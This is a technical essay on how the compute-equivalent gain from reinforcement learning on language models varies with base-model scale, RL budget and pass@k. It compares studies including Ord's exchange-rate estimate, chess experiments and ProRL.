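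If p were 0.1 at every size, this factor would be about 3 for the 7B model, 9 for the 32B model and 14 for the 72B model, and it would approach 22 for even larger models (own arithmetic). In that case, given the levelling off that Tan and colleagues found, the multiple would grow and then become constant. The multiple shrinks only if p rises faster than k. For example, if p were 0.1 for the 32B model but 0.2 for the 72B model, the factor would fall from 9 to less than 4.

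Errors without RL might well fall faster as models grow, for the same reason that k is so low in the smallest models. Tan and colleagues show the scores before RL only in graphs, so p is hard to estimate, and they don't calculate an equivalent amount of pretraining.

An appendix gives an alternative formula that comes closer to measuring the total gain, because it includes the largest reduction in errors that RL could bring at each model size. The fitted values for this reduction are 7 points at 3B, 19 at 7B, 25 at 14B, 33 at 32B and 31 at 72B. The slight fall from 32B to 72B is the only sign in the study that the gain itself might shrink. But the fall is measured in points rather than compute, and a two-point difference is weak evidence because the researchers estimated each value from the first 30% of training.

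### A possible ceiling below 100%

Scores after RL also rise more slowly among the largest models. They are 34% at 7B, 45% at 14B, 54% at 32B and 61% at 72B. In logits, the score increase for each tenfold increase in model size falls from about 1.6 between 7B and 14B to 0.8 between 32B and 72B (own arithmetic). If scores before RL didn't level off in the same way, the line with RL would be shallower than the line without it, and the multiple would be shrinking.

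A ceiling at 100% can't explain this, because the conversion to logits already allows for it, but a lower ceiling might. The best outside model that Tan and colleagues tested, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 66%, and several Qwen3 models did strangely badly, with the 32B version slightly behind the 4B one. Faulty answer keys or a limit on answer length could cause this (the researchers capped answers at 4,096 tokens in training).

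If the highest possible score were 70%, the gain per tenfold increase in size would be 2.2 logits between 7B and 14B, 1.8 between 14B and 32B, and 1.9 between 32B and 72B, so the slowdown beyond 14B would disappear. With the somewhat lower scores in another of the paper's tables, part of the slowdown would remain (own arithmetic). Re-marking the problems that every strong model fails would help show whether such a ceiling exists.

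### The 32B model's early lead

One result suggests that the multiple is smaller for the larger model, regardless of the ceiling. When Tan and colleagues gave each model the same amount of RL compute, the 32B model scored higher than the 72B model early in training. They attribute this to the larger model using more compute per step. The same compute can train the 32B model on about 2.25 times as many RL tokens.

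If the 32B model scores higher than the 72B model after RL, its effective compute must also be higher, provided that more pretraining always raises the score. The 72B model used about 2.25 times as much pretraining compute, assuming both saw the same amount of text, so its multiple must be less than 44% of the 32B model's (own arithmetic). A ceiling on scores can't explain this result, because it can narrow the gap between two models but can't reverse their order.

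This applies only to very small amounts of RL. Even the longest runs in the study used on the order of 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 0.001% of the compute it would take to pretrain the 72B model on 18 trillion tokens (own arithmetic). The 72B model overtook the 32B model as RL continued. When compared after the same number of training problems instead of the same compute, the larger model did better throughout.

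## How the answer depends on the reinforcement learning budget

When Tan and colleagues gave both models more RL, the 32B model's lead over the 72B model disappeared. Effective compute therefore depends on RL compute, R, as well as pretraining compute, C. Two groups using the same base models and RL method could still get different multiples if one kept R fixed and the other raised it with C.

### Two formulas and two spending rules

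A sum formula treats RL compute as a more potent kind of pretraining compute:

E = C + λR

Each FLOP of RL is worth λ FLOP of pretraining, so a model trained with C FLOP of pretraining and R FLOP of RL has a compute-equivalent gain of 1 + λR/C. If R is fixed, RL adds the same amount of effective compute at every scale (the additive reading), and the gain falls towards one as C grows. If R is a fixed fraction of C, the gain is constant.

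A product formula makes RL multiply whatever pretraining has achieved:

E = C(R/R₀)^β

The multiple is (R/R₀)^β, where R₀ is the amount of RL compute at which RL starts to help and β is a positive constant. It is constant if R is fixed and grows in proportion to C^β if R rises in proportion to C.

The table uses λ = 900, β = 1/3 and R₀ = 10¹⁹ FLOP, so that every row starts with a multiple of ten (own arithmetic):

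| Formula | RL compute | Multiple at C = 10²⁴ FLOP | at 10²⁵ | at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | fixed at 10²² FLOP | 10 | 1.9 | 1.09 |
| Sum | 1% of C | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Product | fixed at 10²² FLOP | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Product | 1% of C | 10 | 22 | 46 |

A constant multiple fits either formula, so we can't tell them apart without knowing how the RL budget R changed. Varying R on a single base model is a better test. At 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, ten times as much RL would raise the multiple from 10 to 91 under the sum formula, but only to 22 under the product formula.

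The sum formula can't hold for every budget. If λ is above one, it implies that a developer would do best to spend everything on RL and nothing on pretraining, but RL can't improve a model that never solves a problem. The formula could still be a fair approximation while R is small.

Published experiments have set the RL budget in different ways. Ouyang and colleagues gave all three InstructGPT models the same number of RL attempts. Pretraining compute and the compute per attempt both rose in proportion to model size, so R was roughly a fixed fraction of C, excluding the compute used for grading. Tan and colleagues held R fixed when they compared the 32B and 72B models.

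The chess multiples calculated earlier also assume a fixed R. With 10¹⁸ FLOP of RL for every base model, the multiple grows about eightfold from the weakest to the strongest. If the strongest base model gets 10²⁰ FLOP instead, roughly in proportion to its extra pretraining, its multiple becomes too large to estimate. In chess, then, the multiple seems to grow under either spending rule, and to grow faster when the RL budget rises with pretraining.

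The best way to use a fixed R can differ between base models. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the best number of parallel attempts per problem rises with the compute available for sampling, then levels off at a point that depends on the model's capacity, the size of the dataset and the difficulty of the problems. Using the same number of attempts for every base model would therefore waste more compute on some than on others. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats the number of attempts, their length, the number of updates and the number of parameters trained as a single allocation problem, and also counts the compute used for grading. A fair comparison would use the best allocation for each base model.

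### Running RL until it stops helping

Researchers can also continue RL on each base model until its score stops rising, as Bansal and colleagues did. The score after RL is then that base model's ceiling, A(C), and the multiple is g⁻¹(A(C))/C. This multiple depends on how the ceiling rises with pretraining compute, but not on λ or β.

Neither formula has a ceiling, but we can cap the product formula at some maximum useful amount of RL, R_max. The multiple at that point is (R_max/R₀)^β. If R_max and R₀ are the same for every base model, so is the multiple. If stronger base models can use more RL, their multiple is larger.

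Comparing models at a small fixed RL budget can give a different result from comparing them at convergence. Khatri and colleagues' fitted curves imply that the 8B model had achieved 14% of its eventual gain after 1,000 GPU-hours, and Llama 4 Scout only 8%. After 10,000 GPU-hours, the figures were 93% and 81% (own arithmetic). Stopping both runs early would make RL look less useful for the larger model than it eventually is.

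Reaching convergence takes a lot of compute, however. Shen and colleagues say that estimating ceilings for chess models larger than 20M would take roughly ten times as much RL compute per run. They have ceilings for the 20M models, but calculating the compute-equivalent gain from those also requires a matching curve for models that had no RL.

A score may also stop rising because the model has learned what it can from the available problems. Epoch AI warns that suitable problems are limited and that developers may struggle to write or generate enough varied ones. If a score has stopped rising for this reason, more problems could raise the multiple for the same base model.

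### An exchange rate from OpenAI's training curves

The best-known estimate of how RL compute compares with pretraining compute comes from Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). Ord, who works at the University of Oxford, had no access to the models and worked mainly from charts that OpenAI had published. His argument has three steps:

1. **From RL to inference.** OpenAI's launch charts for o1 show its AIME score rising with RL compute and with inference compute, which is the compute a model uses while answering. Over a 100-fold increase in inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. Over a 100-fold increase in RL compute, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. RL therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so 10,000 times the RL compute matches 100 times the inference compute.
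2. **From inference to pretraining.** A 2021 study of board games by Andy Jones and a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson both suggest that 1,000 times the inference compute is worth about 100 times the training compute.
3. **From RL to pretraining.** Together, these imply that 1,000,000 times the RL compute is worth about 100 times the pretraining compute. That is roughly the increase between one GPT generation and the next, from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

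The exchange rate is the number of tenfold increases in pretraining compute that are equivalent to one tenfold increase in RL compute. Here, six tenfold increases in RL compute are equivalent to two in pretraining compute, so the rate is 1/3. Each tenfold increase in RL compute is therefore equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 10^(1/3), or about 2.2 (own arithmetic).

Some further evidence supports the first step. On a chart that continues from o1 to o3, the AIME score rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, close to the slope Ord expected. He also found that o3, with about ten times o1's RL compute, could match o1's performance using a third as many tokens. On two other tests, the gap between o3 and GPT-5 was similar to the gap between o1 and o3. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but Ord had no figure for GPT-5's.

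The second step is much weaker. Both studies predate reasoning models, and their conversion may not apply to long written reasoning. The o1 and o3 chart allows a rough check without that conversion, since it implies about 15.5 points on AIME per tenfold increase in RL compute. At an exchange rate of 1/3, a tenfold increase in pretraining would have to add about 46 points. Denain estimated that such an increase adds 12 points on GPQA Diamond and 17 on MATH Level 5. If it also added 17 points on AIME, the exchange rate would be about 0.9 (own arithmetic). AIME may well respond more steeply to pretraining than those tests do, but a threefold difference is a lot to assume. Ord's rate could therefore be too low for competition mathematics, on which developers concentrate much of their RL.

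Ord applies one rate to every base model, which amounts to the product formula with β = 1/3. His curves vary RL compute rather than the base model, so they can't be used to test that assumption. His estimate implies that each tenfold increase in both pretraining and RL compute would raise the multiple 2.2-fold, although it is usually read as bad news for RL.

An exchange rate this low is also hard to reconcile with the sum formula. Under that formula, the rate for a small increase in R is λR/(C + λR), which equals 1 − 1/M for a multiple of M (own derivation). A multiple of ten implies a rate of 0.9. If only the training half of Epoch AI's estimate counts, the multiple is about 3.2 and the implied rate is 0.69. A rate of 1/3 implies a multiple of only 1.5. If Ord is even roughly right, RL compute has diminishing returns that the sum formula leaves out.

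### Replies to Ord's estimate

Ord linked the poor scaling of RL to how little information it provides. When a model writes a long solution and receives a single grade, it gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as in pretraining. One commenter on his essay objected that a constant disadvantage can't explain a shallower slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute, its curve would be further to the right on a logarithmic scale but just as steep. Ord agreed that his explanation didn't quite fit. The observed slope doesn't depend on the explanation, but extrapolating it is riskier without knowing its cause.

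Longer answers may be part of the cause. If answers lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, total RL compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If the score also rises with the logarithm of steps, this halves the slope of the score against the logarithm of compute. Ord suggested this calculation in the discussion and noted that DeepSeek-R1's answers had lengthened in roughly this way. If longer answers are part of the cause, developers could improve the exchange rate by controlling answer length during training.

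Another possible cause is a shortage of problems. While RL was cheap, developers could increase compute faster than they could collect problems, and a model that sees the same problems repeatedly learns less from each attempt. The commenter expected developers to spend more on problems as compute became the larger cost, which would bring the slope closer to that of pretraining. His guess was that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same gain, compared with Ord's figure of three. The exchange rate would then be between 0.5 and 0.67, and a tenfold increase in RL compute would be worth a 3.2- to 4.6-fold increase in pretraining compute (own arithmetic). He offered no new data, but the conversion from inference to pretraining is so uncertain that the rate could move this far without contradicting the AIME curves.

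Other commenters objected to using inference as the common unit. A model's score usually levels off as it thinks for longer, and RL may raise the level it reaches. If so, no amount of extra thinking would let the earlier model match scores above its own plateau, and Ord's first step could not be completed. He made his comparison on the straight part of the curve, which doesn't show whether RL raises the plateau.

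### The best split of a fixed budget

The exchange rate also determines how a developer should divide a training budget, and this makes it possible to estimate the rate from the best split. Suppose that, at the current split, 1% more RL compute is worth ρ% more pretraining compute. Adding 1% to RL costs 0.01R, and the equivalent addition to pretraining costs 0.01ρC. If the RL option is cheaper, the developer should move compute from pretraining to RL, and if it is more expensive, the other way. Neither move helps when the costs are equal:

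R/C = ρ

At the best split, the ratio of RL to pretraining compute therefore equals the exchange rate ρ, so RL should get ρ/(1 + ρ) of the total. This holds for any smooth relationship between compute and score, provided that the best split includes both kinds of compute. Ord's rate of 1/3 implies an RL share of 25%, and the commenter's range of 0.5 to 0.67 implies 33% to 40% (own derivation).

RL's best share of the budget changes with scale only if the exchange rate does. One commenter on Ord's essay suggested something like the view that this share must shrink towards zero as budgets grow, because RL scales worse than pretraining. That doesn't follow, since a constant exchange rate keeps the share constant, however low the rate is.

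A more efficient RL method might not change the share either. If a new method achieved the same result with a tenth of the compute, R₀ in the product formula would be smaller and the multiple would rise by a factor of 10^β. The exchange rate and the best ratio of R to C would both still be β.

Effective compute changes little near the optimal split. With an exchange rate of 1/3, giving RL 10% of the budget instead of the optimal 25% lowers effective compute by about 12%, and giving it 50% lowers it by about 16%. Giving RL only 1% lowers effective compute by more than half (own arithmetic). Developers therefore have little reason to find the exact optimum, so their spending is only a rough guide to the exchange rate.

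### Optimal shares in chess

Shen and colleagues used their fitted chess law to search for the best split. For each of 13 model sizes and 260 total budgets, they predicted the score for about 400 ways of dividing the compute. They then found the budget at which each size first became the best choice. At that point, the best RL share was about 20% for the 50M model and 28% for the 680M model. The condition R/C = ρ converts these shares into exchange rates (own arithmetic):

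| Model size | Best RL share | Exchange rate | Pretraining equivalent of ten times the RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50M | 20% | 0.25 | 1.8 times |
| 680M | 28% | 0.39 | 2.4 times |

Ord's 1/3 falls between these rates. The agreement is interesting because the methods have almost nothing in common, but it may be a coincidence. Chess models of this size differ greatly from o1, and Ord's conversion through inference could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

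The rise from 0.25 to 0.39 is more relevant to base scale. Both this rise and the growing multiple in the chess calculation suggest that the same proportional increase in RL helps a larger, better-trained model more. But they come from the same experiments and largely the same fitted law, so they aren't independent evidence.

A wide range of shares around the best split gives almost the same predicted score. Shen and colleagues found that this whole range shifts upwards as the budget grows, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than either share. Changing the reference amount of RL in the law moves the shares by only a few percentage points.

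The trend is steeper in measured runs at a fixed model size. For the 20M model, the RL share of the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew, which corresponds to a rise in the exchange rate from 0.05 to 0.47 (own arithmetic). Part of that rise probably occurs because additional text helps such a small model less and less. A developer who could also enlarge the model would get more from extra pretraining, so the exchange rate would rise less.

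All these exchange rates are for pass@1. At pass@16, RL barely helped the larger chess models, so their exchange rate was close to zero, and the best RL share would be too.

The budget includes SFT, so dividing the RL share by the rest of the budget understates R/C. If SFT took 5% of the budget, the rates would be 0.27 and 0.42 instead of 0.25 and 0.39 (own arithmetic).

The other approximation concerns the baseline. The best split depends on what extra pretraining is worth to a model that will also go through RL, while the multiple is measured against models that never do. Extra pretraining is worth the same in both cases if the multiple is constant at a given R. If effective compute instead rises in proportion to C^1.1, the exchange rate measured in effective compute is 1.1 times the one implied by the split (own derivation). The multiple seems to grow for chess, so the chess rates in the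 table are probably somewhat low.

The multiple reflects the effects of all the RL so far, but the exchange rate describes only the next increase in RL, so even an exact rate would not be enough to calculate the multiple. If RL compute has grown 1,000-fold since it first began to help, a constant rate of 0.25 gives a multiple of 5.6, and a constant rate of 0.39 gives 15 (own arithmetic). The real rate has probably changed over that growth. Early RL might bring a large gain by teaching the model to finish its answers properly, and later RL a much smaller one. Two base models could then have the same exchange rate now but very different multiples.

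### What developers spend on RL

Early reasoning models used very different amounts of RL. The first three figures in this table are Epoch AI's, collected in 2025, and the last comes from a chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, which Ord reproduces:

| Model | RL compute | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10²⁰ FLOP | under 0.01% |
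| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10²³ FLOP | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 20% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | no absolute figure | about 100% |

The two lowest figures are misleading on their own because Microsoft and Nvidia first fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by other reasoning models. Microsoft used o3-mini, and Nvidia used DeepSeek-R1. Llama-Nemotron Ultra performs about as well as R1 with perhaps a sixth of the RL compute, and its original base model had about 13 times as much pretraining as R1's (own arithmetic). This doesn't show that a larger base model needs less RL, because the figure for Ultra leaves out the RL that had gone into R1.

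OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much training compute o1 or o3 used, but it said o3 used ten times as much as o1. Epoch AI takes this to refer to compute for reasoning training. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that spending on RL was still small at every company. He said raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were trying to reach hundreds of millions and then billions.

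In November 2025, Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached Grok 4's ratio but were probably close. If xAI had chosen the best split for a single kind of ability, an equal split between RL and pretraining would imply an exchange rate of one. But an equal split could also make sense at a much lower rate, because RL can teach skills that hardly appear in pretraining text and developers may run short of new text before they run short of problems.

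RL compute could grow very quickly while it was a small part of total training compute. o3 was released only four months after o1. Epoch AI expected that RL compute growing at this pace would reach the limit set by total training compute within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. Before that point, both formulas predict a rising multiple even if the base model stays the same. Afterwards, if developers keep the RL share constant, the multiple keeps growing under the product formula but stops growing under the sum formula. A series of models from before that point could therefore show a multiple that rises for reasons unrelated to base scale.

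Further scaling of RL also adds proportionally more to total training compute as RL's share grows. A tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 9% to the total if RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if the two start out equal. Ord estimates that RL compute had grown about a millionfold by late 2025 while at most doubling total training compute. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by nearly as much, which he considers infeasible.

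That argument concerns increasing RL alone. Under the product formula with his exchange rate, increasing pretraining and RL tenfold together multiplies effective compute by about 22, compared with ten if RL contributed only a constant multiple (own arithmetic). RL alone could therefore be a poor use of an extra FLOP and still increase the gain from larger training runs.

A small RL budget makes the multiple look better than it is, because E/C leaves the cost of RL out of the denominator. When R is 1% of C, this hardly matters. When R equals C, a multiple of ten means only five times the total training compute. The table uses the product formula from the start of this section, with C held at 10²⁴ FLOP (own arithmetic):

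| RL compute, relative to C | Multiple, E/C | Effective compute per FLOP of total training, E/(C + R) | Average pretraining FLOP replaced by one FLOP of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 900 |
| 10% | 22 | 20 | 205 |
| 100% | 46 | 23 | 45 |
| 1,000% | 100 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

At an RL budget of 1%, each FLOP of RL replaces 900 FLOP of pretraining on average, but that average doesn't predict the value of a much larger RL run. In the last row, the multiple is highest, but the developer is wasting most of the budget. Spending a quarter of the same total on RL would give more than five times as much effective compute.

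## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or makes existing ability more reliable

How much a larger RL budget can achieve depends partly on whether RL can teach a model to solve problems that the base model can't solve even with many attempts. RL may only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve that way, in which case the base model limits the gain from RL. If RL can also teach the model to find new solutions, part of the gain may not depend on the base model.

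### How the dispute bears on scale

Suppose a base model solves 20% of problems on one attempt and 50% at least once in a thousand attempts, and RL teaches it to solve that same 50% every time. If base models gain 10 points at pass@1 with every tenfold increase in pretraining compute, the rise from 20% to 50% is a compute-equivalent gain of 1,000 times. This is the largest gain possible for this model from RL that only adds reliability. At pass@1,000 the score is still 50%, so the gain by that measure is one times, or no improvement (own arithmetic).

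This upper limit can rise or fall with scale. A base model with ten times the compute would score 30% at pass@1. If it solved 55% of problems within a thousand attempts, the limit would fall to about 320, and if it solved 65%, the limit would rise to about 3,200 (own arithmetic). So even if RL only adds reliability, the multiple could grow or shrink with scale.

The claim that RL adds new ability doesn't settle whether the multiple grows or shrinks with scale either. Shen and colleagues mention AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned from self-play alone, without first imitating human games. If RL on language models worked like that and brought every base model to the same final score, they would all have the same effective compute, and the multiple would fall tenfold with every tenfold increase in pretraining compute. New solutions would make the multiple grow only if stronger base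 models found enough more of them than weaker ones.

New solutions are also hard to identify, because a language model gives some probability to almost every possible text. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore count a problem as within a model's reach if at least one of a fixed number of attempts passes the check. Even 8,192 failures in a row only show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of success per attempt is below about 0.037%.

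### Base models with hundreds of attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* is the best-known argument that RL makes existing ability more reliable rather than adding new ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with their RL versions on mathematics, using Qwen2.5 models of 7B, 14B and 32B and an 8B Llama model. The RL versions solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at pass@128.

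They also followed one 7B model through RL, testing it on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

| RL steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After the first 150 steps, RL mostly improved the model on problems it had already seen, while its pass@256 on new problems kept falling. If each tenfold increase in pretraining compute raised both scores by one logit, the compute-equivalent gain after 450 steps would be about 18 at pass@1 and 0.6 at pass@256 (own arithmetic). The real slopes are unknown and probably differ, but the gain at pass@256 is below one as long as more pretraining raises that score.

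The pass@1 figure probably overstates how much reasoning improved. Yue and colleagues gave the base model no solved examples in the prompt, and it often produced badly formatted answers, so part of the measured gain comes from learning the format.

With 256 attempts at a problem, a model may reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so lucky guesses could inflate pass@256. To check this, the researchers read each model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. The base model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL version did for 23 of 25. The researchers also found the same reversal in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

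RL doesn't always cause this decline and can leave the range of solvable problems about the same. In a comparison of six RL algorithms on the same 821 problems, pass@256 ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, and three of the six slightly beat the base model. Since the base models overtook the RL versions at every size, these results put the multiple at or below one for large k, but they don't show whether it changes with scale.

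### Prolonged training of a 1.5B model

The main counterexample is Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, which Nvidia trained with a method called ProRL. ProRL uses far more RL steps than usual and a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. Nvidia reported that on some tasks the starting model never succeeded, however many attempts it had, while the trained model succeeded every time. The starting model was already a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, so this is evidence about RL on a reasoning model rather than a base model.

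Wu and colleagues, who include some of ProRL's developers, retested that claim with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. They gave clearer formatting instructions and accepted more ways of writing an answer, because the starting model often wrote correct answers in a form the checker rejected. On a hard graph-coloring task, the starting model solved 12% of problems on one attempt and the ProRL model solved 96%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a task about dice probabilities, the starting model solved no problems in its first four attempts but solved all of them within 8,192.

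A few gains survived. On boxnet, a planning task, the ProRL model still led its starting model by 49% to 35% after 16,384 attempts. This gap could reflect greater reliability rather than new ability, because the starting model needed about 32 times as many attempts to reach both 15% and 34% (own arithmetic). That is roughly what we would see if RL had made correct answers 30 times more likely on each hard problem. If the pattern continued, the starting model would reach 49% after about half a million attempts. A solution that rare is unavailable in practice, so much of the dispute is about how many attempts should count.

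Across 3,404 mathematics, science, programming and factual questions, a later version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved. Sampling luck alone would produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, so the net loss is probably real. Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics, in areas where the starting model had presumably had less training.

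The RL method may explain some of the losses. ProRL made 16 attempts at each problem, and its gains stopped after about 3,000 steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued from that point with 512 attempts per problem, and the mathematics score rose again. They argue that some apparent limits of RL come from exploring too little. When a batch contains more reward than penalty, an update can lower the probability of every answer the model didn't sample, including correct ones. A solution with a 1% chance is missing from 85% of batches of 16 attempts, but from only 0.6% of batches of 512 (own arithmetic).

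Sampling more attempts per problem would also weaken one argument for a growing multiple. Raising a model's success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 1% makes useful groups of attempts about nine times as common when each group has 16 attempts, but only about 2.5 times as common when it has 512 (own arithmetic). The weaker base would catch up in what it can learn from each problem, though it would need 32 times as many attempts per problem.

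This may change the multiple, but that remains a conjecture. The proof in *BroRL* covers a single update to individual tokens, and the experiment uses one model size. Other experiments found less benefit from more attempts. Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts from 8 to 32 and improved pass@k only slightly, while Bansal and colleagues found that more attempts didn't change the final result of RL on their 1B model.

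### Pass@16 in chess

The chess experiment with models of 20M to 680M parameters gives the clearest sign that the compute-equivalent gain can change in opposite directions at pass@1 and pass@k as models get larger. RL raised pass@1 at every size. At pass@16, the 20M model improved sharply early in RL and then more slowly, while the larger models stayed nearly flat and sometimes got slightly worse. For those larger models, spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than RL did.

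Since more pretraining did help, the multiple at pass@16 must be close to one for the larger models and above one for the smallest. It therefore seems to shrink with scale, whereas the multiple calculated earlier from pass@1 results grows.

SFT may account for part of this difference. Shen and colleagues measured RL against models after SFT, which had already raised pass@16 at the larger sizes. If they had measured from the pretrained models instead, the multiple for SFT and RL together might have been steadier at pass@16.

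### How reinforcement learning changed individual moves

Chess also let the researchers see how RL changed the model's choice of moves. For each position, they sampled 128 pieces of reasoning to estimate the probability the model gave each legal move. They first tested whether RL only exaggerates the model's existing preferences, by raising every probability to the same power and rescaling the results. This rule fit the data only moderately well, and the best-fitting power varied greatly between positions.

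They then sorted the changes by what happened to the correct move:

- **Amplification:** the correct move was already among the model's top three choices, and RL made it more likely.
- **Discovery:** the correct move had a probability below 5%, and RL brought it into the top three.
- **Wrong-move amplification:** the correct move stayed outside the top three, and RL strengthened the wrong move that the model already preferred.

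Amplification was the main effect on easy puzzles. On harder ones, discovery and wrong-move amplification were both more common. RL can therefore find rare correct moves without raising pass@16 much, because it also makes some wrong answers harder to avoid.

Making each step more reliable can amount to new ability on the whole problem, because a puzzle needs several correct moves in a row. If a solution takes three moves and the model already makes each with a probability of 4%, none of the moves is really new, but the model completes the solution on only 0.0064% of attempts and almost never finds it in 16. If RL raises the probability of each move to 40%, the model completes the solution on 6.4% of attempts and finds it at least once in 16 attempts about 65% of the time (own arithmetic). Wu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the tasks on which the ProRL model kept its lead.

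If RL finds new solutions this way, pretraining still has to supply the separate steps, so RL can add ability while its value still depends on the base model's scale. But after RL, the chess models considered more alternatives at each position without looking further ahead, and they still struggled with continuations of more than five moves.

### Direct RL and RL after fine-tuning

Bansal and colleagues attribute the narrowing to SFT. When they applied RL directly to checkpoints of their 1B model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on grade-school mathematics. When they applied SFT first, pass@32 rose considerably during SFT and then fell slightly during RL, while pass@1 continued to rise. Their explanation is that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so RL refined what the model had already learned instead of exploring.

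This can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues studied had also gone straight from pretraining to RL, and their base models still outperformed the RL-trained ones at large k. The two studies' results may be more consistent than they seem, because *RL Excursions* stops at 32 attempts, and the base model might catch up with more attempts.

The strength of the base model could also matter. A 1B model early in pretraining misses many easy problems even with 32 attempts, so RL has room to improve pass@32. The Qwen2.5 models had much more pretraining and could already solve most of the problems within a few hundred attempts. This explanation fits the chess results, where only the smallest model gained much at pass@16. It also fits the earlier finding in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that RL helped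 only modestly once pretraining had covered much of the material.

The multiple at a fixed k therefore plausibly starts above one for weak base models and approaches one, or falls below it, as base models improve. None of the language-model studies tests this with one RL method across a wide range of model sizes. The 1B checkpoints don't yet show the decline, since RL on competition problems added about as many points at pass@32 as at pass@1.

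SFT can also widen the range of problems a model solves. In one comparison by Wu and colleagues, a 7B model solved 63% of the Minerva problems within 256 attempts before further training, 67% after SFT and 55% after RL on the same dataset. With one attempt, the RL version solved 41% and the SFT version 36%. The compute-equivalent gain from post-training as a whole could therefore exceed one at pass@256 even if the RL stage lowered the score.

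### Three sizes of reasoning model

Wu and colleagues also give scores for three sizes of model on OlympiadBench, a set of 675 competition problems. The starting models are all distilled from DeepSeek-R1. "Within reach" here means solved at least once in 8,192 attempts for the two smaller models and 4,096 for the largest:

| Model size | One attempt, before RL | One attempt, after RL | Within reach, before RL | Within reach, after RL |
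|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.6% | 64.6% | 92.7% | 89.3% |
| 7B | 66.7% | 73.9% | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| 14B | 72.1% | 77.7% | 95.9% | 95.6% |

The compute multiple at pass@1 seems to shrink as the base model grows. If model size is a proxy for pretraining compute and scores in logits are linear between sizes, RL was equivalent to about 3.7 times the compute for the 1.5B model and 2.6 times for the 7B model (own arithmetic). The 7B figure requires extending the line slightly beyond 14B. The average over five mathematics tests gives multiples of about 3 for the 1.5B model and 2 for the 7B model.

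This is weak evidence about scale, because the 1.5B model had ProRL's unusually long training and the two larger models were trained with a different method. Longer answers don't explain the 1.5B model's gain, because its average answer on the five tests fell from about 10,400 tokens to 6,500.

Something other than the limit on reliability seems to have reduced the multiple. If RL had made the 1.5B and 7B models solve every problem within their reach on the first attempt, extending the same line would give both a multiple of roughly 400 (own arithmetic). That extrapolation is far too long to trust in detail, but the actual multiples are so much smaller that RL must have left most of the available improvement unused. Even if RL can only add reliability, a better method could raise the multiple a great deal without a larger base model.

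With thousands of attempts, the RL versions solved slightly fewer problems at all three sizes, so these results don't suggest a multiple above one. But we can't calculate how far below one it is, or whether it changes with scale, because the starting models' scores stop rising between 7B and 14B. Measuring a compute-equivalent gain at very large k requires a harder test, on which more pretraining still lets models solve new problems.

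## How far the published estimates can be compared

The studies disagree about the effect of scale partly because they measured different things. In this table, "calculated" marks a direction that we worked out from a study's figures, not one based on a multiple that the study reports.

| Study | Base models | What varied | RL compute | Task and measure | Multiple as the base grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
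| Ouyang and colleagues | 2 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP | parameters | same number of attempts | following instructions, human preference | unknown |
| Epoch AI | about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | developer | undisclosed | science and mathematics, accuracy | unknown, bases too similar |
| Bansal and colleagues | 2 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP | tokens and, separately, parameters | until scores stop rising | mathematics, pass@1 to pass@32 | constant or slowly falling (calculated) |
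| Shen and colleagues | 6.5 × 10¹⁶ to 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | both | same for every base | chess, pass@1 | rising (calculated) |
| Shen and colleagues | as above | both | several amounts | chess, pass@16 | falling (calculated) |
| Qi and colleagues | 8 × 10²⁰ to 5 × 10²¹ FLOP | mostly tokens | same recipe | mathematics, one answer | falling or no trend, depending on the baseline (calculated) |
| Hou and colleagues | 9B to 200B | parameters | same reward model | mathematics, science and code, accuracy | falling (calculated) |
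| Tan and colleagues | 5 × 10²² to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | parameters | same for every size | mathematics, error rate | unclear |
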